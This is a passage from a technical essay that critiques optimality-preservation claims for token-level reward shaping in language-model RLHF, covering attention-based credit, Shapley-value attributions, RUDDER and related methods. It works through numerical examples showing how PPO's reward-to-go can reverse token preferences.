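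On this reading the proposition itself is false. A policy that always writes d after A is a counterexample. The predicted completion at A is "A d", so A gets a reward of 0.2 whichever token comes next. The additive reward is then 1.1 for c and 1.4 for d, so the policy is optimal for ABC's reward. The ordinary reward is 1.0 for c and only 0.8 for d, so the policy is not optimal there.

For policies that sample their tokens, Chan and colleagues suggest taking expectations. If c and d are equally likely, Φ(A) is the average of 0.9 and 0.2, or 0.55. The potential then rises by 0.45 for c and by 0.25 for d, while the shares are 0.1 and 0.6. Both pairs average 0.35 because the change in Φ always equals the share on average over the policy's next token. But the theorem requires them to be equal for each token.

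In training, Chan and colleagues give PPO a list of token rewards for the response the model wrote, and they hold each episode's total constant. This fits the reading in which the finished response determines the shares, so the table above describes what PPO receives.

### Newer versions of the theorem

Researchers have since extended the 1999 theorem to potentials that depend on more than the current state, but ABC does not meet the condition of the most general extension (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024). *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* aims to add exploration bonuses, which often depend on an agent's whole history, without changing what the agent finally learns. It allows the potential to depend on anything, including the rest of the episode, but at every step the expected final potential minus the current one (with γ = 1) must not depend on the action taken there.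 For ABC's potential, this difference is the attention share still to come. At state A it does depend on the action, since it is 0.1 if the model writes c and 0.6 if it writes d.

The same paper shows that if the potential Φ can look ahead, any reward can be written as a potential difference at every step except the last, by setting Φ to minus the sum of all the rewards still to come. The guarantee that the optimal policy is preserved therefore comes entirely from the extra condition.

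Forbes and colleagues also give a recipe for making a bonus safe: pay it as usual, and at the last step subtract everything paid before. Applied to a bonus of w·αₜ·r(x,y), the recipe leaves the last token with

r(x,y) − w·r(x,y)·(α₁ + … + αₙ₋₁) = w·αₙ·r(x,y) + (1 − w)·r(x,y).

This is exactly ABC's mixed form, so the mixed form fixes the problem at the end of the response. A published invariance theorem nearly covers this form, but it assumes that the bonus at each step does not depend on later actions, and ABC's shares do depend on them. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats this assumption as the condition for the guarantee.

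A weaker condition is available too. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, ask only that the best actions in each state remain the best, and they prove that some rewards manage this without having the potential form. ABC doesn't satisfy this condition either. Counting from A onward, the additive form pays 1.1 for c and 1.4 for d, although c leads to the better response. (PPO judges tokens by the rewards that follow, so this is a practical problem as well.)

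Forbes and colleagues describe an earlier mistake of this kind. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method for turning any ordinary reward into a potential-based one. In 2022 Behboudian and colleagues proved that the method could change the optimal policy. It kept the first action of an episode optimal, but not necessarily the later ones.

A designer could easily build an attention-based reward that does have a potential. In a left-to-right reward model, one pass over the response also produces the attention weights and the head's score at every earlier position. The designer could multiply each prefix's score by the weight its newest token gives itself, assign that product to every token but the last, and give the last token whatever remains of r(x,y). These credits would not depend on later tokens and would add up to the score, so they would pass the test. They might not be useful,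 though, because a token's attention to itself may be only weakly related to its importance to the reader.

### What the totals guarantee

ABC's attention weights add up to one, so the shares add up to r(x,y) on every response. The mixed form therefore gives each response the same total as the ordinary reward, so it has the same optimal policy for whole responses, as in the theorem from *RUDDER* (2018) that Li and colleagues use for RED. Chan and colleagues wanted this conclusion, but it follows here from equal totals, a weaker property than the one their proof relies on.

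In the additive form, the rewards for a response total 2·r(x,y), which has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving the KL penalty. In the example, if the reference policy chooses c and d equally often after A and the KL coefficient is 0.1, the optimal policy writes c 98% of the time instead of 88%. So the additive form, which the proposition covers, changes the optimal policy when the coefficient is fixed. Chan and colleagues' training settings include a controller that adjusts the coefficient to keep the KL divergence near a target. If it hit the target exactly, it would cancel the doubling.

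The mixed form avoids the problem at every w, including w = 1, but Chan and colleagues write that the proposition would not hold at w = 1. They treat the mixed form as the ordinary reward multiplied by 1 − w, plus a shaping term. Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change the optimal policy (again, without a KL penalty), but at w = 1 the factor is zero and only the shaping term is left. This worry would be justified if the shares were real shaping with a zero end potential, because they would then add up to the same number for every response to a prompt, and a model trained on them alone would learn nothing about which responses score well. But the shares add up to the response's whole score, and in Chan and colleagues' own sweep the model did best at w = 1.

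The paper's remark that mixing keeps the total constant is further evidence that the attention term is not real shaping. Real shaping would add the same amount to the total for every response to a given prompt, so the differences between totals would be scaled by 1 − w. The total stays at r(x,y) only because the attention shares redistribute the score.

None of this depends on attention, because any weights that add up to one over the response give the same total, even weights drawn at random after the response is finished. Chan and colleagues also test a variant, ABC-D, that takes its weights from the language model they are training instead of the reward model. Those weights change throughout training, but the optimal policy for whole responses stays the same because the total is held constant.

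Later papers have repeated the stronger claim. *SCAR* states that ABC preserves optimality through potential-based shaping, and *RED* cites Chan and colleagues among its sources for the shaping guarantee. The citation is unnecessary because RED has a valid potential of its own.

Holmes and Chi (2025), in *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards*, are more careful about a related method. They train a transformer to predict an episode's total reward, then estimate each step's contribution by blocking the final attention row everywhere except at that step. The method is not potential-based, and nothing forces its estimates to add up to the total. They acknowledge that the sums may differ and that work within the potential-based framework can offer stronger guarantees, and they rely on experiments to support their method.

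### The uniform split

As a baseline, Chan and colleagues spread the score evenly, giving each of the n tokens in a response r(x,y)/n, so the credits always add up to the score. However, each credit depends on the final score and the final length, which are unknown while the model is still writing. In the example, A earns 0.5 before c and 0.4 before d, so it would again need two potentials. Even if every response scored 1.0, the first token would earn 0.5 in a response of two tokens and 0.1 in a response of ten. A potential would exist only if, among responses with the same first token, the score were proportional to the length.

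Like ABC's mixed form, the uniform split therefore has equal totals but no potential. Chan and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and they describe the uniform split as a version of the method in Gangwani, Zhou and Peng's *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (2020).

The original method, by Gangwani and colleagues, also starts from an even split, but it then averages the credit for each action over all the episodes in which the agent took that action in that state. The reward for an action is, up to scale, the average return of those episodes. For text, this is the average score of the responses that begin with a given prefix. If the set of episodes is fixed, this credit depends only on the prefix, as a potential-based reward requires, but the total credit for a response no longer matches its score.

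This reward can rank the best response below another. Suppose the example has a second opening, token B, which continues with e (score 1.1) or f (score 0), and each of the four responses counts equally in the averages. The average is 0.9 for A and 0.55 for B. The response "A c" then earns 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9, while "B e" earns only 0.55 + 1.1 = 1.65, although it has the highest score. Gangwani and colleagues present their reward as a substitute objective and don't claim that it keeps the optimal policy. They also update the averages as the agent learns. Once the policy learns to continue B with e, the average for B climbs toward 1.1 and the error in the ranking can disappear, provided the policy still tries B often enough.

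## Why equal totals are not enough for actor-critic training

ABC's mixed form keeps the optimal policy the same even without a potential, because the totals are equal. However, PPO compares tokens by the rewards that follow them rather than policies by their average totals, and redistribution can change those rewards without changing any total.

### What RUDDER proves

The defence goes back to *RUDDER*, in which Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues try to speed up learning in games and grid worlds with delayed rewards. They define a *sequence-Markov decision process*, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, as usual, but the reward may depend on the whole sequence. Two such processes are *return-equivalent* if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected total reward in both. They then have the same optimal policies, because an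 optimal policy is one that maximizes the expected total reward from the start, and that total is the same in both processes for each policy.

This proof does not require a reward to be known when the agent acts. Arjona-Medina and colleagues define a redistribution as any fixed procedure that preserves each sequence's total reward, and say such procedures "can be very general". They treat *causal* redistributions, in which the expected reward at each step depends only on the sequence so far, as a special case. The theorem therefore covers ABC's mixed form and the uniform split, even though in both the credit for a token depends on what comes after it.

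Their own method is causal. A recurrent network predicts the episode's total at every step, each step's reward is the change in that prediction, and an extra reward at the end makes up for any prediction error. They also consider two attribution methods, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, that use later steps to compute the credit for earlier ones. They prefer prediction differences because they regard credits that depend on later steps as random rewards with high variance.

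In addition to the variance problem, an action's reward can depend on what the policy chooses next. In the example from the previous section, A's share is 0.9 if c follows and 0.2 if d follows. Training changes how often the policy chooses c or d, so even if A's share is treated as a random reward, its distribution shifts during training.

The appendix to *RUDDER* comes close to this objection when it discusses look-ahead advice, the version of shaping whose potential depends on the action as well as the state. It points out that these rewards are non-causal because they depend on future actions, so an agent can't use them directly to select the best action. *RUDDER* doesn't extend the warning to redistribution in general. Instead, it says that its learning algorithms remain valid for non-optimal redistributions because the optimal policies stay the same. *RED* repeats this claim as "robustness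 to redistribution strategy". RED avoids the problem because its credits come from prefix scores, but the general claim isn't true of every algorithm.

A lemma in the same appendix shows that, given any opening of a response, two strictly return-equivalent processes (those whose totals match on every episode) have the same expected total when it is counted from the first step. To rank the possible next tokens correctly, a trainer therefore has to include the credit that the earlier tokens end up receiving, which reward-to-go leaves out.

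### The gradient with and without earlier rewards

Let G be the total credit c₁ + … + cₙ of a response, and suppose that each credit is a fixed function of the finished response, as in ABC with a frozen reward model. The expected total is the sum of π(y|x)·G(y) over all responses. A policy-gradient method differentiates this sum with respect to the network's parameters. Since ∇π = π·∇log π, and the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the gradient is

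E[Σₖ ∇log π(yₖ|sₖ₋₁) · (c₁ + … + cₙ)].

Every token gets a push in proportion to the total of the whole response. This formula is exact whatever the credits depend on.

Now split the total at token k into the earlier credit, c₁ + … + cₖ₋₁, and the reward-to-go, cₖ + … + cₙ. If the prefix s already fixes the earlier credit at some number C, the average contribution of that credit at s is

Σₐ π(a|s) · ∇log π(a|s) · C = C · ∇Σₐ π(a|s) = C · ∇1 = 0,

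where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. The probabilities always add up to one, so pushing every token by the same amount has no effect on average. Trainers can drop the earlier credit without changing the expected gradient, and the updates usually become less noisy.

Introductions to the subject often justify this step by "causality". Siboni (2026), in *On the “Causality” Step in Policy Gradient Derivations*, notes that they frequently don't make clear where the past rewards disappear, and supplies the missing derivation. The proof in OpenAI's *Extra Material*, a supplement to its reinforcement-learning course, writes each reward as R(s,a,s′). A reward of that form depends on one transition, which rules out credits that depend on the future. The RUDDER group states the condition explicitly in a later paper, *Convergence Proof for Actor-Critic Methods Applied to PPO and RUDDER*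 (Holzleitner, Gruber and colleagues, 2020), which derives the reward-to-go gradient on the assumption that a reward "only depends on the past but not on the future".

Without that assumption, the dropped term survives. Let B(s,a) be the average credit that the tokens in s receive when a comes next and the policy writes the rest. The contribution that reward-to-go leaves out at s is

Σₐ ∇π(a|s) · B(s,a).

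This is guaranteed to vanish only if B(s,a) is the same for every a. Otherwise, the algorithm compares tokens by Q(s,a) − B(s,a), where Q(s,a) is the average score of the responses that continue from s with a. A token can then rank higher because it leads to a better response, or merely because it reduces the credit given to earlier tokens.

In ABC, the reward-to-go at token t is r(x,y)·(αₜ + … + αₙ), the score times the total attention on that token and all later ones. When scores are positive, the policy can increase this product by writing text that shifts the reward model's attention toward the end. Shifting attention toward the start increases it when scores are negative.

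The problem can also be described in terms of *baselines*, numbers that trainers subtract from the total to reduce noise. Reward-to-go is the total minus the earlier credit, so the earlier credit acts as a baseline. A baseline that varies with the token being evaluated generally biases the gradient. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies baselines that deliberately use future information to separate an agent's skill from its luck. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the method chooses future information that is independent of the current action. The 2020 paper warns that unbiased learning relies on accurately estimating and minimizing any dependence between the two. Neither ABC nor the uniform split has a comparable step. This warning seems to be the closest published argument to the objection,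 although it concerns baselines rather than redistributed rewards.

### The example under PPO

For the choice between c and d after A, the numbers are as follows:

| | c | d | c minus d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole total | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Earlier credit, paid to A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Reward-to-go | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 |

If p is the probability of c, the gradient with respect to the log-odds of c is p(1 − p) times the number in the last column. Using the whole total gives 0.2·p(1 − p), which pushes toward c. Using reward-to-go gives −0.5·p(1 − p), which pushes toward d and is two and a half times as strong. The difference, 0.7·p(1 − p), is the term the algorithm dropped.

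Even a perfect critic gives the wrong advantages. When c and d are equally likely, it predicts a reward-to-go of 0.35 at A, so the advantages are −0.25 for c and +0.25 for d. The correct values are +0.1 for c and −0.1 for d. Changing λ in GAE makes no difference, because a perfect critic's later TD errors average out to zero.

If the reference model chooses c and d equally often, training with a KL penalty settles where the log-odds of c equal c's reward minus d's, divided by the KL coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.2, training on the total reward gives log-odds of 1, or a 73% chance of c. Training on reward-to-go gives log-odds of −2.5, or an 8% chance of c. Without the penalty, training on reward-to-go would make the model write d every time.

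The policy that writes c 73% of the time is still optimal for ABC's shares, as the equal-totals argument implies. But PPO moves away from this policy, even though those shares are the rewards PPO receives.

The mistake also affects earlier choices. Suppose there is no KL penalty and the model can instead open with B, which always leads to a response scoring 0.9. No credit comes before the first token, so reward-to-go evaluates that token correctly, given how the model continues. Since the model has learned to follow A with d, opening with A earns 0.8 and opening with B earns 0.9. It learns to open with B and no longer writes "A c", the only response that scores 1.0.

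Mixing in the ordinary reward weakens the effect. With weight w on the attention shares, the reward-to-go is 1 − 0.9w for c and 0.8 − 0.2w for d, so c stays ahead only if w is below 2/7, or about 0.29. The last column shows where training settles with a KL coefficient of 0.2:

| w | Reward-to-go for c | Reward-to-go for d | Final probability of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 73% |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 57% |
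| 2/7 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 8% |

Below 2/7 the order is right but the gap is too small, so the penalized policy is still wrong at every w above zero.

These numbers are invented, and they make the reversal large. In general, reward-to-go is higher for the worse of two tokens when switching to it lowers the total credit on earlier tokens by more than it lowers the score. This can't happen at every token with real attention weights, or Chan and colleagues' model would hardly have done best at w = 1. But one token rarely changes a long response's score by much, so a modest shift in attention could reverse a close choice. To find out how often this happens, one could sample several continuations from the same prefix and compare the spread in the prefix's total credit with the spread in scores.

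### The uniform split favours certain lengths

*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes the uniform split as an intuitive way to redistribute a return. It's also the easiest redistribution to analyse. If each of n tokens gets r(x,y)/n, then after k tokens the reward-to-go is

r(x,y) · (n − k)/n.

When all responses have the same length, the fraction (n − k)/n is the same for every continuation of any prefix, so under the uniform split the better continuation also has the higher reward-to-go. In the example, c gets 0.5 and d gets 0.4. The uniform split therefore keeps the optimal policy when there is no KL penalty.

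The KL penalty changes this, because the gap between c and d has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.1. With a KL coefficient of 0.2, the model ends up choosing c 62% of the time instead of 73%. The gap shrinks more toward the end of a long response. At the last of 200 tokens, the difference in reward-to-go is only 1/200 of the difference in score, which has the same effect there as a KL coefficient 200 times as large.

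If lengths vary, the ranking of responses can change too. Suppose the model has written 100 tokens and can either finish at 120 tokens with a score of 1.0 or go on to 200 tokens with a score of 0.6. The reward-to-go is 1.0 × 20/120 = 0.17 for the short response and 0.6 × 100/200 = 0.30 for the long one. The long response would have the higher reward-to-go with any score above 0.33, because stopping early leaves most of the credit with tokens that the model has already written.

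Negative scores bias the model toward shorter responses instead. If both responses score −1.0, the short one has a reward-to-go of −0.17 and the long one −0.50, so the model learns to stop sooner. This is a problem because the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. Comparisons only determine differences between scores, so an engineer could add 5 to every score and fit the data equally well. Under the uniform split with reward-to-go, that change would encourage the model to write longer responses.

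ABC probably has a similar bias. A longer response spreads the reward model's attention over more tokens, which tends to move credit from the existing prefix to the continuation unless the attention is concentrated on the opening.

### No effect, or possibly a different target

If an algorithm weights each token by the response's total reward, the gradient is correct, but redistributing the reward across tokens has no effect. Only the sum of the credits enters the update, and that sum equals the original score, so each sampled response produces the same update as it would without redistribution. For the credits to matter, the algorithm has to treat tokens in the same response differently, and then equal totals no longer guarantee that it moves toward the same policy.

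Some algorithms give each token only its own credit and ignore the rewards that follow. *RUDDER* includes policy-gradient methods of this type. They are justified if the redistribution is *optimal* in the paper's sense, meaning that after any step the expected sum of later rewards is zero. Equal totals don't ensure this condition. When it holds, each expected reward is the difference between two successive Q-values, so a token's own credit is enough.

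Holzleitner and colleagues prove that RUDDER converges, but they say explicitly that convergence in their framework doesn't imply convergence to an optimal policy. In the version they analyse, a network learns to predict each step's redistributed reward, and the policy favours actions with high predictions. Given ABC's shares, the predictions after A would converge to 0.1 for c and 0.6 for d, and the policy would converge on d.

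*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) still uses the equal-totals defence, applying it to models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The method builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and gives every token in a response the same advantage, based on how the response's score compares with the group's. RREDCoT multiplies this advantage by a separate weight σ for each token. Ielanskyi and colleagues argue that if the weights in a response add up to one, RUDDER's theorem guarantees the same optimal policy and the objective stays unbiased.

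But the theorem concerns the total reward of a response, while the weights in RREDCoT multiply the individual gradient terms. These terms point in different directions, so weights that add up to one don't preserve their sum. Even equal weights of 1/n, which Ielanskyi and colleagues give as the standard case, change the expected update. These weights divide each response's advantage by its length, so each token in a good 100-token answer is reinforced twice as strongly as each token in an equally good 200-token answer, and each token in a bad answer is discouraged less if the answer is long.

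DR-GRPO divides by a fixed maximum length instead of the response length n. This scales all updates by the same number without changing their direction, so it keeps the optimal policy. Dividing by n changes the optimal policy because it weights long and short responses differently. Ielanskyi and colleagues say the reverse, arguing that DR-GRPO changes the optimal policy because its weights don't add up to one.

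Unequal weights can reverse an order here too, though GRPO's comparison with the group partly protects against this. Add a third ending e to the example, with a score of 0, and let the three endings be equally likely. The average score is 0.6, so the advantages are 0.4 for c, 0.2 for d and −0.6 for e (ignoring GRPO's division by the standard deviation). If ABC's attention weights serve as σ, c gets 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 and d gets 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, so d receives the stronger push. As e becomes rare and the average rises toward 0.8, d's advantage shrinks to zero and c receives the stronger push. The reversal is therefore temporary, at least without a KL penalty to stop training partway.

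### Repairs

The simplest repair is to fix each token's credit when the model writes it and give the last token whatever remains of the total reward. Suppose A always receives 0.55, the average of its two attention shares. Then c gets the remaining 0.45 and d the remaining 0.25, so the gap is 0.2 again. Any other fixed credit for A, even 100, would preserve the gap, because it would lower the credit for both endings by the same amount. By the test from the first section, such credits have a potential, so the reward-to-go gradient has the right expected value.

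*Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher et al., 2020) presents a method of this form. The method aligns a few successful demonstrations, using a technique biologists use to compare proteins, to build a profile of what successful episodes have in common. It then scores each new episode against this profile after every step. The reward for a step is the change in this score, scaled by a constant to match the size of the original returns. After the episode, a final reward equals the original return minus the sum of the step rewards. The paper states that the step rewards depend only on the past and that the totals match on every episode, which are the two properties that matter here.

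*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* also describes earlier work that trains a network to give each state-action pair a reward, so that the rewards in an episode add up as nearly as possible to its return. These rewards don't depend on the future, but their sum only approximates the return. Adding the difference to the final reward, as before, would make the sum exact.

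For ABC, an engineer could train a small network to predict, from the prefix alone, how much credit the newest token will eventually receive. The trainer would use that prediction as the token's immediate reward and add the rest of the score at the last token. This keeps the token's average attention-based credit and removes the part that depends on what the model writes next. If the predictions are poor, the last token's reward includes a large correction, and the reward is nearly as delayed as before. The engineer could also use a potential instead of attention, as RED does with its prefix scores.

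All of these repairs work only if the algorithm passes the final reward back to earlier tokens. An algorithm that credits each token with only its own reward never does this. PPO does, but only weakly until the critic has learned to predict the final reward, so misleading per-token rewards can still steer early training, as they can with RED.

A method can also use what happened later and correct for doing so. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) corrects with a ratio, which is the probability of an action given what happened later, divided by the probability that the policy gave it at the time. Suppose c and d are equally likely after A. The model always chose c in responses that score 1.0, so the ratio for c is 1/0.5 = 2. It never chose c in responses that score 0.8, so the ratio there is 0. The average of ratio times score is then ½ × 2 × 1.0 + ½ × 0 × 0.8 = 1.0, the correct value for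 c.

The method can condition on a future state or on the final return, but only the return is of much use for text. A later state in text contains every token written so far, so the earlier choice is already known and the ratio adds nothing to ordinary sampling. Conditioning on the return requires another network to estimate how likely each token was given that return, and errors in those estimates bring back the bias.

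## Shapley values and other attributions as token rewards

Attention weights are only loosely related to what changes a reward model's score. A more direct test is to remove part of a response and score what remains. *Feature attribution* methods, developed to explain neural networks, do this systematically. In 2025, two groups turned the results into token rewards. Cao and colleagues use Shapley values in SCAR, and Koo and colleagues combine several attribution methods. Both groups say that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy. But in both schemes a token's credit depends on the text that follows it, so any such guarantee has to come instead from the token rewards adding up to the original reward for the whole response.

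### How a Shapley value divides a score

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. A function v gives the amount that each subset of the players, or *coalition*, would earn on its own. Suppose the players join one at a time. Each newcomer changes the earnings by some amount, which depends on who has already joined. A player's Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible joining orders. For N players, the formula is

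φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! · (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S runs over the coalitions without player i. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

In any single order the changes telescope from v(∅), the value of the empty coalition, to the value of the full group. Their averages therefore satisfy

φ₁ + … + φ_N = v(everyone) − v(∅).

Game theorists call this *efficiency*. Shapley showed that only one division is efficient and meets a few fairness conditions, such as equal credit for players who contribute equally and no credit for a player who never changes anything. None of these conditions concerns the order in which the players actually acted.

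RED credits each word with the change in score when words are added in order from left to right. The Shapley value averages over all orders, including those in which later words are added before earlier ones, so the credit for an early word depends on later words.

### SCAR's construction

In SCAR, the players are units of the response, which are tokens for short responses, phrases for medium ones and sentences for long ones. To find v(S), Cao and colleagues keep the units in S where they are, fill the other positions with blanks, and score the result with the reward model. A weight α between 0 and 1 mixes the Shapley values with the ordinary reward. The last token of unit i gets α·φᵢ, where φᵢ is the unit's Shapley value, and the last token of the response also gets (1 − α)·r(x,y). The paper uses α = 0.8 for film reviews and instruction following, and α = 1 for summaries.

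Unlike ABC's shares, these credits can have either sign. Cao and colleagues show a film review, scored 10, that concedes some scenes were "initially disturbing to sit through" and ends by praising "a deeply powerful and moving story". SCAR gives "moving" 4.0 and "powerful" 2.2, and it gives several words in the concession negative credits. ABC gives most of the 10 to the tokens near the end, including the full stop.

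The reward model has to score texts with phrases missing, which were rare or absent in its training data. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, makes the same criticism of earlier methods that score partial responses, and presents SCAR as the solution. Yet a sentence with random phrases blanked out is probably less like the training data than an ordinary prefix is. Zhang, who co-wrote the SCAR paper, does list the assumption that reward models can score partial sequences among SCAR's limitations. Poor scores make the credits less useful but don't change their totals.

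Cao and colleagues define the value of the empty coalition, v(∅), as 0 so that the credits add up to the whole score. A real reward model will usually give a blank (fully masked) response some other score, b. The standard SHAP software, which they use, normally scores the masked text and returns credits that add up to r(x,y) − b. Without a correction, SCAR's total is r(x,y) − α·b. This is harmless if b depends only on the prompt, but b may also vary with response length because the masked text has as many positions as the response, and the instruction task allows responses of 8 to 256 tokens.

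Setting v(∅) to zero restores the totals, but it also adds b/N to every unit's credit, where b is the score of a blank response, because each unit comes first in 1/N of the orders. If b is −3 and the response has ten units, each unit loses 0.3. Splitting b evenly this way brings back the length bias of the uniform split. When b is negative, training on reward-to-go gives the model an incentive to stop early.

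The units can also depend on later text, because SCAR parses the response after the model has finished it. For example, "The old man" is a phrase in "The old man sleeps", but in "The old man the boats" the phrase is "The old" and "man" is the verb. SCAR places a phrase's credit on its last word, so with a correct parser the credit would fall on "man" in the first sentence and on "old" in the second. Sentence boundaries are more stable, but a sentence's credit still depends on the sentences after it.

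Computing exact Shapley values requires a score for each of the 2^N coalitions. Cao and colleagues therefore use *Owen values*, which arrange the players in groups and average only over orders in which the members of each group join consecutively. When a player joins, every other group has thus joined either completely or not at all. SCAR takes nested groups from a parse of the text, which reduces the number of scores to roughly N². Even so, 1,000 training steps on the summarization task took 48 GPU-hours with tokens as players and 7 GPU-hours with phrases. The players' contributions still telescope in every order that the Owen value averages over, so the approximation does not change the totals.

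### What SCAR's proof establishes

The proof of SCAR's invariance theorem announces potential-based shaping but never gives a potential. Cao and colleagues subtract the ordinary reward from SCAR's reward, which leaves α·φᵢ at the end of each unit and an additional −α·r(x,y) at the last token. They then add up this difference over the whole response, where it comes to

α·(φ₁ + … + φ_N) − α·r(x,y) = 0.

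Every policy therefore has the same expected total under both rewards.

Given v(∅) = 0, this makes the theorem true for every α, with or without a KL penalty. The proof doesn't support the paper's later statement that SCAR preserves the optimal policy "via potential-based reward shaping". Zhang restates the theorem without a proof.

Cao and colleagues mention a better definition of v(S) but did not implement it. The policy would keep the units in S and write the rest, and v(S) would be the average score of the completed texts. This would remove the holes from the text, but it would not supply a potential, because Shapley values would still average over all the orders in which units can be added, including those that add later units before earlier ones.

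### "Not bad" and "not good"

An invented example shows what can go wrong. A model has written "not" and can finish with "bad" or "good". The reward model wants praise, and it gives these scores:

| Text | not | bad | good | not bad | not good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.2 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

With v(∅) = 0 and two words there are only two joining orders, so each Shapley value is the average of two changes. In "not bad", the credits are

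φ(not) = ½·[−0.2 + (0.6 + 1.0)] = 0.7,
φ(bad) = ½·[−1.0 + (0.6 + 0.2)] = −0.1.

In "not good", they are

φ(not) = ½·[−0.2 + (−0.6 − 1.0)] = −0.9,
φ(good) = ½·[1.0 + (−0.6 + 0.2)] = 0.3.

The token rewards add up to the correct totals, 0.6 for "not bad" and −0.6 for "not good". But "not" earns 0.7 in the first response and −0.9 in the second, so no potential function can produce these rewards. After "not", the model earns −0.1 for "bad" and 0.3 for "good", although "not bad" is the better response by 1.2 points. PPO, which Cao and colleagues use, compares next words by this reward-to-go, so it pushes the model toward "not good".

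The reversal comes from the way Shapley values treat combinations. Separately, "not" and "bad" score −0.2 and −1.0, a sum of −1.2. Together they score 0.6, so the combination is worth an extra 1.8. The Shapley value gives half of that to each word. That seems fair as an explanation of the score, but "not" is already on the page when the model chooses "bad", so half the benefit of the choice goes to a word that the choice can no longer affect. RED would give "not" its own score of −0.2 and leave all of the combination's value to the second word. The second word would then earn 0.8 for "bad" and −0.4 for "good", a gap of 1.2, as it should be. (This assumes that a prefix scores the same as the text with its later words blanked out.)

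The same is true of longer responses. Any score can be written as a sum of contributions from single units, pairs, triples and so on. The Shapley value divides each contribution equally among the units involved, while a left-to-right difference assigns all of it to the last of them. If every contribution came from a single unit, and blank text scored zero, the two methods would agree and SCAR's credits would have a potential. But reward models are useful largely because their scores also depend on how units combine.

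Mixing in the ordinary reward helps, but in this example the published α is too high. The reward-to-go is 0.6 − 0.7α for "bad" and −0.6 + 0.9α for "good", so "bad" stays ahead only when α is below 0.75. The last column gives the probability of "bad" where training would settle, if the reference model chooses the two words equally often and the KL coefficient is 0.2, SCAR's value for reviews and instructions:

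| α | Reward-to-go for "bad" | Reward-to-go for "good" | Final probability of "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | −0.60 | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.15 | 88% |
| 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 40% |
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 12% |

Cases like this one are easy to invent but hard to count in real text. Negation is common, though, and so are concessions like the one in Cao and colleagues' film review, where much of the opening clause's effect depends on what follows. The repair suggested for ABC would also work here, using each unit's Shapley value, computed on the text so far, as its fixed credit.

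### Koo and colleagues' attributions

Koo and colleagues start from a broader family of methods. An *additive feature attribution* approximates the reward model's output for a partly masked text with a simple sum,

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ,

where zᵢ is 1 if token i is present and 0 if a mask replaces it. The coefficient φᵢ is the token's attribution. LIME, one such method, masks random subsets of tokens, collects the reward model's scores, and fits the coefficients by regression. SHAP fits the same kind of formula with weights chosen so that the coefficients are Shapley values.

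Their worked example is the sentence "I like apples", with a made-up score for every masked version. The single words score 0.3, 0.5 and 1.2. "I like" scores 0.9, "I … apples" 1.3, "like apples" 1.7 and the full sentence 2.1, while the fully masked text scores 0. For "I", the formula gives

⅓·0.3 + ⅙·(0.9 − 0.5) + ⅙·(1.3 − 1.2) + ⅓·(2.1 − 1.7) = 0.317.

The same calculation gives 0.617 for "like" and 1.167 for "apples", which add up to exactly 2.1. These match the published 0.32, 0.62 and 1.17. (Two of the four intermediate steps in the paper use scores that are not in its table, but the final sum uses the right ones.)

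Koo and colleagues also compute Owen values in practice, and say that these provably equal Shapley values. In general they don't, as their own example shows if "like" and "apples" form a group:

| | I | like | apples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.32 | 0.62 | 1.17 | 2.10 |
| Owen values | 0.35 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 2.10 |
| Formula printed by Zhang | 0.35 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 3.85 |
| Softmax shares of the score | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1.05 | 2.10 |

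The third row uses Zhang's formula for the Owen value, which does not divide the credit within a group. Every member gets the whole group's credit, so the totals no longer match. Zhang describes the value correctly in words, and the SHAP software does divide the credit, so the error should matter only to someone who programs the formula as printed.

The last row is closest to the reward Koo and colleagues use. They put the attributions through a *softmax*, which replaces each φₜ with exp(φₜ) divided by the sum of these exponentials over the response, so the resulting shares are positive and add up to one. Then, following Chan and colleagues, they multiply each share by the score. They give these token rewards weight w₁ and the ordinary reward weight w₂ = 1 − w₁, so the scheme resembles ABC's mixed form with attributions in place of attention. It can also mix SHAP, LIME and attention, each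 with its own weight.

The weights are chosen by *Bayesian optimization*, a search method for settings that take a lot of time or compute to test. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next setting. Koo and colleagues run 25 trials. In each, they train the language model on 80 samples with a given set of weights, then measure its average reward on validation prompts. Each trial continues from the best checkpoint so far, so a later trial may do better partly because the language model has had more training.

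They describe the search as finding the weights whose optimal policy performs best. If their invariance claim holds, every choice of weights has the same optimal policy, so none can be better than another by that criterion. The search can then only find weights that help a short training run make more progress, which may well be worth having.

### The proof of Proposition 1

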